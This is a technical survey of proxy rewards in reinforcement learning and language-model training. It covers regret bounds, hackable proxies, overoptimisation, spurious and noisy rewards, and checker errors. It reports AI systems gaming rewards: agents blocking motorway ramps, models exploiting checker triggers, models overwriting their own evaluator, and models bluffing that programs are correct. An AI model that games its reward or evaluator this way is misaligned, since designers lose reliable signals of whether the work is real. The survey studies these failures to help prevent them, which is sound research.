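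Yackley and Lane do not know why the proxy did so badly on Census-Income. They could detect the failure because the exact score, although slow to use at every step of a search, is quick to calculate once for the finished diagram.

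## Conditions on proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

Potential-based rewards cannot repair a poor proxy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a designer can lose by optimising one. The *regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option with the highest proxy score. For any set of options and any proxy:

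regret ≤ (shortfall + underestimate of one option) + largest overestimate of any option

The shortfall is the best true value minus the chosen option's true value, and the underestimate is the chosen option's true value minus its proxy score. The bound holds for any option, so we can choose the one that makes the bracketed expression smallest.

| Option | True value | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
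| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 11 |

Proxy 1 underestimates the best option, A, by 10 points, but the regret is only 2 because B is chosen instead. The bound calculated with B is also 2, since B falls 2 short of A and Proxy 1 neither underestimates B nor overestimates any option. Proxy 2 scores A and B correctly but overestimates C by 9, so C is chosen and the regret is 8. The bound calculated with A is 0 + 0 + 9 = 9. The bound calculated with C, whose underestimate is −9, is 8 − 9 + 9 = 8, which equals the regret.

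A proxy can therefore underrate most good options without much harm if it scores one of them accurately, but overrating even one option can ruin the result. Applying the bound to the best option also gives the earlier guarantee of 2ε for proxies that are never wrong by more than ε.

Buckman and colleagues apply the bound to agents that learn only from a fixed set of past data. Such an agent has little evidence about most policies, and most policies are bad, so the policy with the highest estimate is often a bad one that was overestimated by chance. They recommend *pessimism*, which means subtracting each estimate's uncertainty before comparing policies. If the scores from proxy 2 could be wrong by 1 for A and B and by 9 for C, the reduced scores are 9, 7 and 2, so the agent chooses A. A pessimistic agent needs good data about only one good policy, whereas an agent that ignores uncertainty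 needs good data about every policy. A cruder form of pessimism penalises any departure from the policy that produced the data, and it may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

The bound assumes that the optimiser finds the highest-scoring option, but training can get stuck before reaching it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers training that makes outputs more probable if they score above the model's current average. Suppose the average score is 0.3, the best answer scores 1.0 but is rare, and a common bad answer scores 0.6. Training can then make the bad answer more common and stall for a long time, even though the proxy ranks the best answer first.

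### Unhackable proxies

A designer might want a proxy that is safe however far training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The definition allows either reward to rank two policies equally when the other does not.

They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so its true reward can't be lower even if it skips the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which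 earns more true reward.

The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans the kitchen scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but higher on the true reward, at 1.4.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The result still holds when only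 policies with nearly the highest proxy reward are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for finite lists of policies. For any finite list whose visit frequencies do not all lie on one straight line, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still prefers some to others. To find one, we can change the true reward gradually and stop when two policies tie, just before their order reverses. For example, if we lower the reward for cleaning the kitchen from 1 to 0, cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning both the attic and the kitchen. Below 0, their order reverses. This method does not work with only two policies, because a tie would leave the proxy with no preference.

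A hackable reward is not necessarily unsafe to optimise, although Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are unsafe because they are almost certainly hackable. The two-room proxy is hackable over random policies, yet a robot that maximises it always cleans the attic and the bedroom, which is at least two thirds of the job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot infer from hackability whether the resulting policy performs well, badly or catastrophically. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues even if training would never find it. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

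### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a standard that more proxies can meet. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, produces. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. In one of its simulations, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short journeys. The two correlate when people drive normally, but cars trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps. This kept traffic on the motorway fast and left other drivers stuck on the ramps.

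They prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations under the base policy. Then:

gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gain in true reward is also measured in standard deviations. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, the formula guarantees an improvement only when g is above 0.8. At this divergence g cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee covers only a narrow range. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) criticises the method's worst-case guarantee as weak.

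In experiments, a penalty on this divergence worked well. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with a penalty on changes in the policy's actions alone, which is closer to what developers use for language models. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
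| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The insulin task shows why states matter. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give doses that were each slightly below normal but together took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent.

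These results are somewhat optimistic because each figure comes from the penalty strength that worked best. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength without knowing which one works best.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimising a proxy often raises true reward at first and then lowers it. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more of it the further its point lies in that direction. If the angle between two rewards is zero, they rank all policies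 identically. Any other angle allows some disagreement, but a small angle allows much less than a large one.

A two-dimensional example shows the rise and fall. Suppose the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60 degrees to the right of it.

1. Training starts inside the shape and moves straight up. Each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5.
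2. The policy reaches an edge that slopes up to the left. The fastest way to raise the proxy is now along this edge, where each unit of distance goes 0.8 to the left and 0.6 up.
3. The proxy still rises, by 0.6 per unit. The true reward changes by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.866 × 0.8, or about −0.39.

If the angle were 30 degrees, the true reward would keep rising along the same edge, by 0.12 per unit.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the proxy is scaled so that its direction has length 1, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. In the example, a limit of 60° gives sin θ = 0.87, so training stops at the edge, where the gain drops to 0.6. With a limit of 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training continues.

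The rule works because a move at an angle φ to the proxy could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward. If that sum is more than 90 degrees, the move could lower the true reward. The sum exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos φ, the proxy's gain per unit of movement, is below sin θ. When training always takes the steepest route, this gain never increases again, so there is no reason to resume training.

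The rule protects against the worst true reward within the limit, but the actual one may be much more favourable. If the true reward in the example pointed 60 degrees to the left, moving along the edge would raise it by 0.99 per unit, and stopping would forgo all of that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in small simulated worlds, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward, and collected 30,400 results. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of cases. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. In the remaining cases, about four in five, stopping early could only lower the true reward. The losses were smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

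The experimenters knew both rewards, but a designer has to estimate the angle between them, perhaps by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the rule may stop too late or not at all. The method therefore makes most sense when a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Means treated as ends

A nearly correct proxy can still lead to the worst policy if the agent can collect the wrong reward repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, and then reaches the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

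Suppose the true rewards per time step are 0 for waiting, −1 for the intermediate state and 20 for the goal, and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that always tries to leave takes 102 steps per round on average and earns a reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives 0.2 for the intermediate state instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. An agent that keeps moving earns 20.2 per round, or 0.198 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 0.2 per step, so staying there is now the best policy under the proxy. That policy's true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible, although the misplaced reward is only a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

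Marklund and colleagues find that an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot return to the rewarding states often but can easily stay in or return to states that are useful only as steps towards them. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, so how often real tasks meet both conditions is still an open question.

Rewards learned from people can easily contain this error. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward to their choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends close to the goal because of what will happen next, but the program fits the reward as if they judged only what the clip shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward for each state equals the future reward people expect from it, plus a constant. In their example, an agent trained on that reward stays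 in the intermediate state whenever the goal is valuable enough.

In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The same reward estimates would have been harmless if they had been used as potentials, with the agent rewarded only for changes in them, because staying still would then have earned nothing.

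### Features the proxy leaves out

Many proxies count only part of what people value because the rest is hard to measure. In the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising such a proxy makes things worse, building on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. The proxy rises with some features and does not depend on the others.

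In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss if both features start at 3, but a small gain if both start at 2.

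Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which optimising a proxy can do arbitrarily large damage, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. In the example, beauty cannot go below zero, so a world that starts at 2 and 2 still benefits. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every measure of value with a lower bound, even though proxies can fail under those measures too.

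Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave us worse off than doing nothing. For instance, a university department that maximises its number of publications may end up with papers of no significance, and no number of papers could make up for that.

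Neth argues that anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a function faces a dilemma, because the true measure of value is too complex to write down and a simple substitute will eventually cause harm. He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The paper's most promising remedy is to stop when things get worse and look for a better proxy, but this requires noticing the decline, which may be delayed or have causes other than the proxy.

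The argument is valid, but Actual Balance already assumes most of the conclusion, namely that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present state. Whether that is true depends on the case. The assumption about resources can also fail. For example, a person who walks more to raise a step count usually becomes fitter too, and could not reach a higher count by giving up fitness. Optimisation threatens omitted features when they compete with the measured ones, but much less so when the same activity produces both. As Neth acknowledges, the theorem describes only the end of optimisation, so it does not rule out a long period in which the proxy improves things.

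### Learning from many proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest replacing the single proxy with a large collection of specific requirements. Each requirement is a proxy with its own loss function, set of situations and threshold for acceptable average loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement for resembling human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in rare emergencies. A model gets no credit for doing better than a threshold requires, so smoother driving on wide roads cannot compensate for crashes. The thresholds also remove an assumption behind the theorem on omitted features, because the score stops rising once the model meets every requirement.

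The designer trains on some of the proxies and keeps others for testing. If the test proxies are independent random draws from the same collection, they show how well the model meets requirements it was not trained on. Suppose the designer wants evidence that the model violates at most 5 per cent of all requirements by more than 0.1, with losses running from 0 to 1. For this, 120 new proxies with 35 examples each are enough, according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formulas. If the model violated more than 5 per cent of requirements by that much, each test would have at least a 2.5 per cent chance of detecting a violation, so the chance of the model passing all 120 would be at most 0.975¹²⁰, or just under 5 per cent.

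They also prove how much testing it takes to measure the gap between performance on the training proxies and performance on the whole collection. The numbers of proxies and examples needed both grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many of each. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. All these results require the designer to fix the model before testing it, so anyone who uses the test results to choose or adjust a model needs new proxies to test that model.

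For training, they propose a method that concentrates on the requirements the models fail:

1. Give all training proxies equal weight and train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Use new examples to measure how far the model is above or below each threshold.
3. Increase the relative weight of the proxies with the worst results and train another model.
4. After many rounds, keep all the models and pick one at random for each use.

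With high probability, this collection of models meets every training requirement on average if some single model can meet them all with room to spare and each training run comes close enough to the best possible result for its weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show that ordinary training comes this close. With 100 proxies, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires about 24,000 rounds, each with its own trained model. Since the guarantee covers only the average over these models, some of them may still violate a requirement badly.

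The main open question is when success on the training proxies carries over to new ones. The tests can detect a failure to generalise, but the paper has no theorem giving the number of training proxies that would prevent it for a large neural network. Designers also have to build a collection that represents what they want. A self-driving car could pass every test and still be dangerous to cyclists if no proxy in the collection involves them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it helps to train.

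## Reinforcement learning tests with correct, noisy and random rewards

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a language model's answer against a key or run its code on tests. Training on such checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a higher test score after this training can be weak evidence that the reward caused the improvement, even though the reward is given for correct answers and so seems almost identical to what the designer wants.

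Most of these experiments use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average, as in the maze training, but also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. An update then makes the tokens (words and word fragments) in answers with positive values more probable and those in answers with negative values less probable.

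Replacing the checker with a coin toss gives a control, like the random score in the gopher-trap experiments. If the model is usually right, most of the rewarded answers will be right, but so will most of the penalised ones, and the two effects cancel on average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such a reward carries no information about correctness. Swapping the answer key for any other would leave the probability of every possible training run unchanged.

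### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
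| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Changing the chance of a reward to 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent also led to large gains, though at different speeds. Never giving a reward changed nothing, because every answer's reward then equals its group's average.

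Among other model families, the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after developers had collected the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

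Part of the gain on MATH-500 may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the model's score with a standard prompt. Critics measured the untrained model's score at 64.3 per cent, according to *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the research by the chip company Graphcore. From that starting point, random rewards added 6.5 points, less than half the 14.2 points added by correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, two points less than random rewards did.

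### Existing habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a useful habit of writing Python code in answers, even though the model could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 35.0 per cent of answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 per cent. Forcing the untrained model to start with a sentence about using Python also raised its score, by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points.

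The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains why random rewards would favour the habit by pointing to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that prevents large changes in token probabilities. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20 per cent above its earlier value, rewards no longer push it up, though penalties still push it down. The reverse applies after a fall of more than 20 per cent.

*Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how clipping can favour tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping pushes it back from either side. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can push it up but never down.

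When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the share of answers containing code did not rise in the same way over 650 training steps. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping cannot explain the gains.

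Comparing the sizes is not decisive, because with random rewards the ordinary signal averages to zero, while a small bias can accumulate over hundreds of steps. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation, though both teams found results varied greatly between runs of the same experiment.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model's training data included the MATH-500 test. When given the first 60 per cent of each question, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed no questions exactly and answered 2 per cent of the incomplete ones correctly.

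They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined the model's performance. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers and giving partial credit for close ones, so the absence of memorised answers may not fully explain the different results.

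In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the trained model. On MATH-500, misleading rewards made the correct answers more predictable to the model but made the full text of questions and answers less predictable. When the team copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layers 18 to 20 seemed especially important for recovering the new correct answers. Llama did not show this pattern. However, the team classified a question as leaked whenever the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which could also include questions it had learned to solve or merely to answer in the right format.

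### Stronger models and more prepared models

Chen and colleagues argue that gains depend on how strong the model already is. They tested a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. With random rewards, it improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains, although it may also have memorised test questions. This weakens the claim that memorisation is enough to produce the gains. It does not rule out that memorisation contributes, because Chen and colleagues say the Llama model's predecessors also showed signs of contamination.

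Chen and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing. If *n* of 16 answers are right, a perfect checker gives the right answers a combined reward of *n*(16 − *n*)/16 above the group average. Random rewards give right answers no advantage on average, whatever the model's ability, so that whole amount is lost. The loss is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when fourteen are, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that random rewards harm strong models less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are right, so a small loss doesn't imply a strong model.

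Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model more directly. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly after the start of a later stage with more carefully chosen data. In each of 16 pairs of runs, both versions learned from the same stored answers and random rewards. On answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. On answers written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the answers cannot explain why the later version gained more, because both versions learned from the same ones.

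In another experiment, they trained a later version of OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. Training can therefore strengthen a general way of responding to mathematics questions even when the training questions contain no problem to solve.

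Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated word problems, so memorised test questions cannot fully explain them. But the gains were unreliable. At one point in OLMo-2's development, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. Across the twelve versions from the later training stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. The best runs gained more than these averages, but a designer with only random rewards could not identify them, because that requires the correct answers.

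Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, though existing habits and prompt effects also contribute. The OLMo results show that random rewards can sometimes help without memorised questions, but nobody has yet established why. The earlier theorems separate the bias of a search from the information in its score. Training can bring out many abilities that a pretrained language model already has, but a genetic algorithm that starts with random traps has no useful bias for a random score to bring out.

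### What counts as evidence for a proxy

A proxy reward shows task alignment only if it improves a model more than an uninformative reward does, on test questions the model has not seen. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, so a 20-point gain from a new reward would not show alignment. Testing on questions the model has already seen can also hide a good reward's advantage, since both the good reward and the uninformative one may help the model recall the answers.

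A proxy reward might beat a random one by teaching the model to put its answer where the grader expects it, without improving its mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, therefore recommends comparing new rewards with both random rewards and rewards for format. It also recommends testing several model families and reporting how much results vary between runs. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

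### Errors in the checker

Real checkers are usually somewhere between perfect and random. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a right one. If these errors occur at random, with rates FP and FN, a right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is:

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

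Theory predicts that random errors slow learning in proportion to J, and models can tolerate many of them. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30 per cent of the rewards reversed, so J alone does not determine the outcome.

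Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time, and the checker also accepts any answer containing a certain word. An answer without the word earns an average reward of 0.3 and an answer with it earns 1, so training makes the word more common. If few answers contain the word at first, the checker's initial error rate can be too low to reveal the problem.

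Gupta and Joshi's review includes examples of both kinds of error:

| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker |
| Accepts any answer starting with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| A judge accepts phrases that merely introduce reasoning | 94.3% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Incomplete tests accept some faulty programs | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 |

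The first two results come from a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues. When they made a trigger work only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because doing so brought too little extra reward. In the last example, the model could not make the faulty tests accept more bad programs, so the errors inflated its reward without doing further damage.

Egashira and colleagues found that using a trusted checker at every tenth step let stalled models keep learning. To prevent collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and the models still produced the trigger.

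### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising a learned reward affects the quality it is supposed to represent. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, and optimised language models against those proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

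Later studies found similar failures even when the reward was an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only a model's predictions, although the task was to find the rule behind them. From about step 250 of training, the checker's score kept rising but performance on the intended task stalled. When another team rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority vote, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the training reward rose.

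The curves can also take other shapes. When models could overwrite their own evaluator, their first attempts to do so sometimes failed, and they returned to the task before exploiting the evaluator successfully later. A designer who stopped monitoring after the first failed attempts would have missed the later exploit.

### Right answers with uninformative reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker does not reward every property a designer may want. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may rely on that text to check the result. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of such reasoning:

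- *Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's answer changes, on average, when the experimenters cut the reasoning short at different points. If the model would give the same answer with the same probability after reading only the question, causal importance is zero.
- *Sufficiency* is how often another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. The experimenters first remove the answer from the reasoning.

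Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The two measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

The model often did not need its reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately was about 5 points more accurate on average than one trained to reason first. Where either measure ended high, the model trained to reason first was about 18 points more accurate. Rewarding the final answer thus encourages useful reasoning mainly when the model needs it to get the answer right.

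On eight tasks where the model's reasoning had been uninformative, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger one, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also improved.

Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, with about the same accuracy. But both measures are proxies, and a model could, for example, raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning. The improvement remained in a stricter test that removed restatements of the question. Sufficiency also requires only that the other model's two answers agree, so reasoning that clearly leads to a wrong answer can still score well.

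### When rewards teach bluffing

An input on which a program fails proves that it has a bug, but passing tests cannot prove that the program is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when a model is rewarded for both claims. The model earns *b* whenever it calls a program correct, and *r* if it calls the program buggy and gives an input that reveals a bug. Bluffing that a buggy program is correct therefore always earns *b*.

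If the model's attempts to find a bug succeed with probability *p*, they earn *pr* on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when:

*pr* / *b* > 1

One of the tested models found a valid input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. If calling a program correct earns 1 point, finding a bug must therefore earn more than 1 / 0.735, or about 1.36 points.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with two code models, logic problems in four conditions, and grade-school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving honest answers on at most 20 per cent of the relevant items. In six conditions, they found ratios on both sides of the threshold for collapse. The range between those ratios included 1 in four conditions and lay slightly below 1 in the other two. This range was wide for both code models, from 0.95 to 2.

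Runs just below the threshold could recover because training also made the model better at finding valid evidence. To test this, the team replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic problems, honesty fell in all four runs with the real checker but recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. All four lottery runs collapsed. This comparison isolates the value of checking more clearly than the Qwen experiments, since both groups started with the same model and expected reward.

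Training changed the collapsed models' answers, but the models seemed to retain the information they needed to answer honestly. In ten collapsed models, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations could still largely separate the two kinds of logic problem.

Rewarding honest answers too heavily can also make models worse at recognising correct programs, because the push towards calling buggy programs buggy affects how they judge correct ones. At a reward ratio of 3, the code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80 and 74 per cent beforehand. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training.

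The mathematics experiment concerned honesty about uncertainty. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model that is right with probability *p* breaks even by answering when:

λ = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The model tested was right 70.1 per cent of the time when it answered, so its break-even penalty was about 2.3. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but by the end of both runs with a penalty of about 9, it claimed not to know the answer to almost every problem. The larger penalty discouraged wrong answers but also taught the model to claim ignorance about problems it could often solve.

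Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for valid evidence at first and reducing it once the model has improved. They tested this on the harder logic problems. After a first stage that rewarded only answers with valid evidence, three runs stayed at least 67 per cent honest with an evidence reward too small to keep the original model honest. When they trained the original model with that smaller reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered to at most 47 per cent.

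## Evolutionary search over programs, tested on data the search never saw

A language model can also take part in an optimisation without any change to its weights. It writes candidate programs for an evolutionary search, and an automatic evaluator scores them. Researchers use such searches to improve algorithms, scientific software and AI agents. Most evaluators cover a limited set of cases, so a higher score may only mean that a program suits those cases. A *held-out test* measures the intended property on cases the search never used, which helps show whether the improvement extends to other cases.

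### Language models as a source of mutations

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established the method, and many later systems use much the same loop:

1. The system picks one or more high-scoring programs from an archive.
2. It shows their code and scores to a language model and asks for a better program.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The program joins the archive, where its score affects how often later rounds build on it.

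*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older genetic programming, which changes code with no information about what the code computes. Most random changes to a working program break it. A language model has learned from a vast amount of existing code, so the programs it changes usually still run and often use methods known to be useful. In the terms of Montañez's theorems, the search is strongly biased towards sensible programs before any scores influence it.

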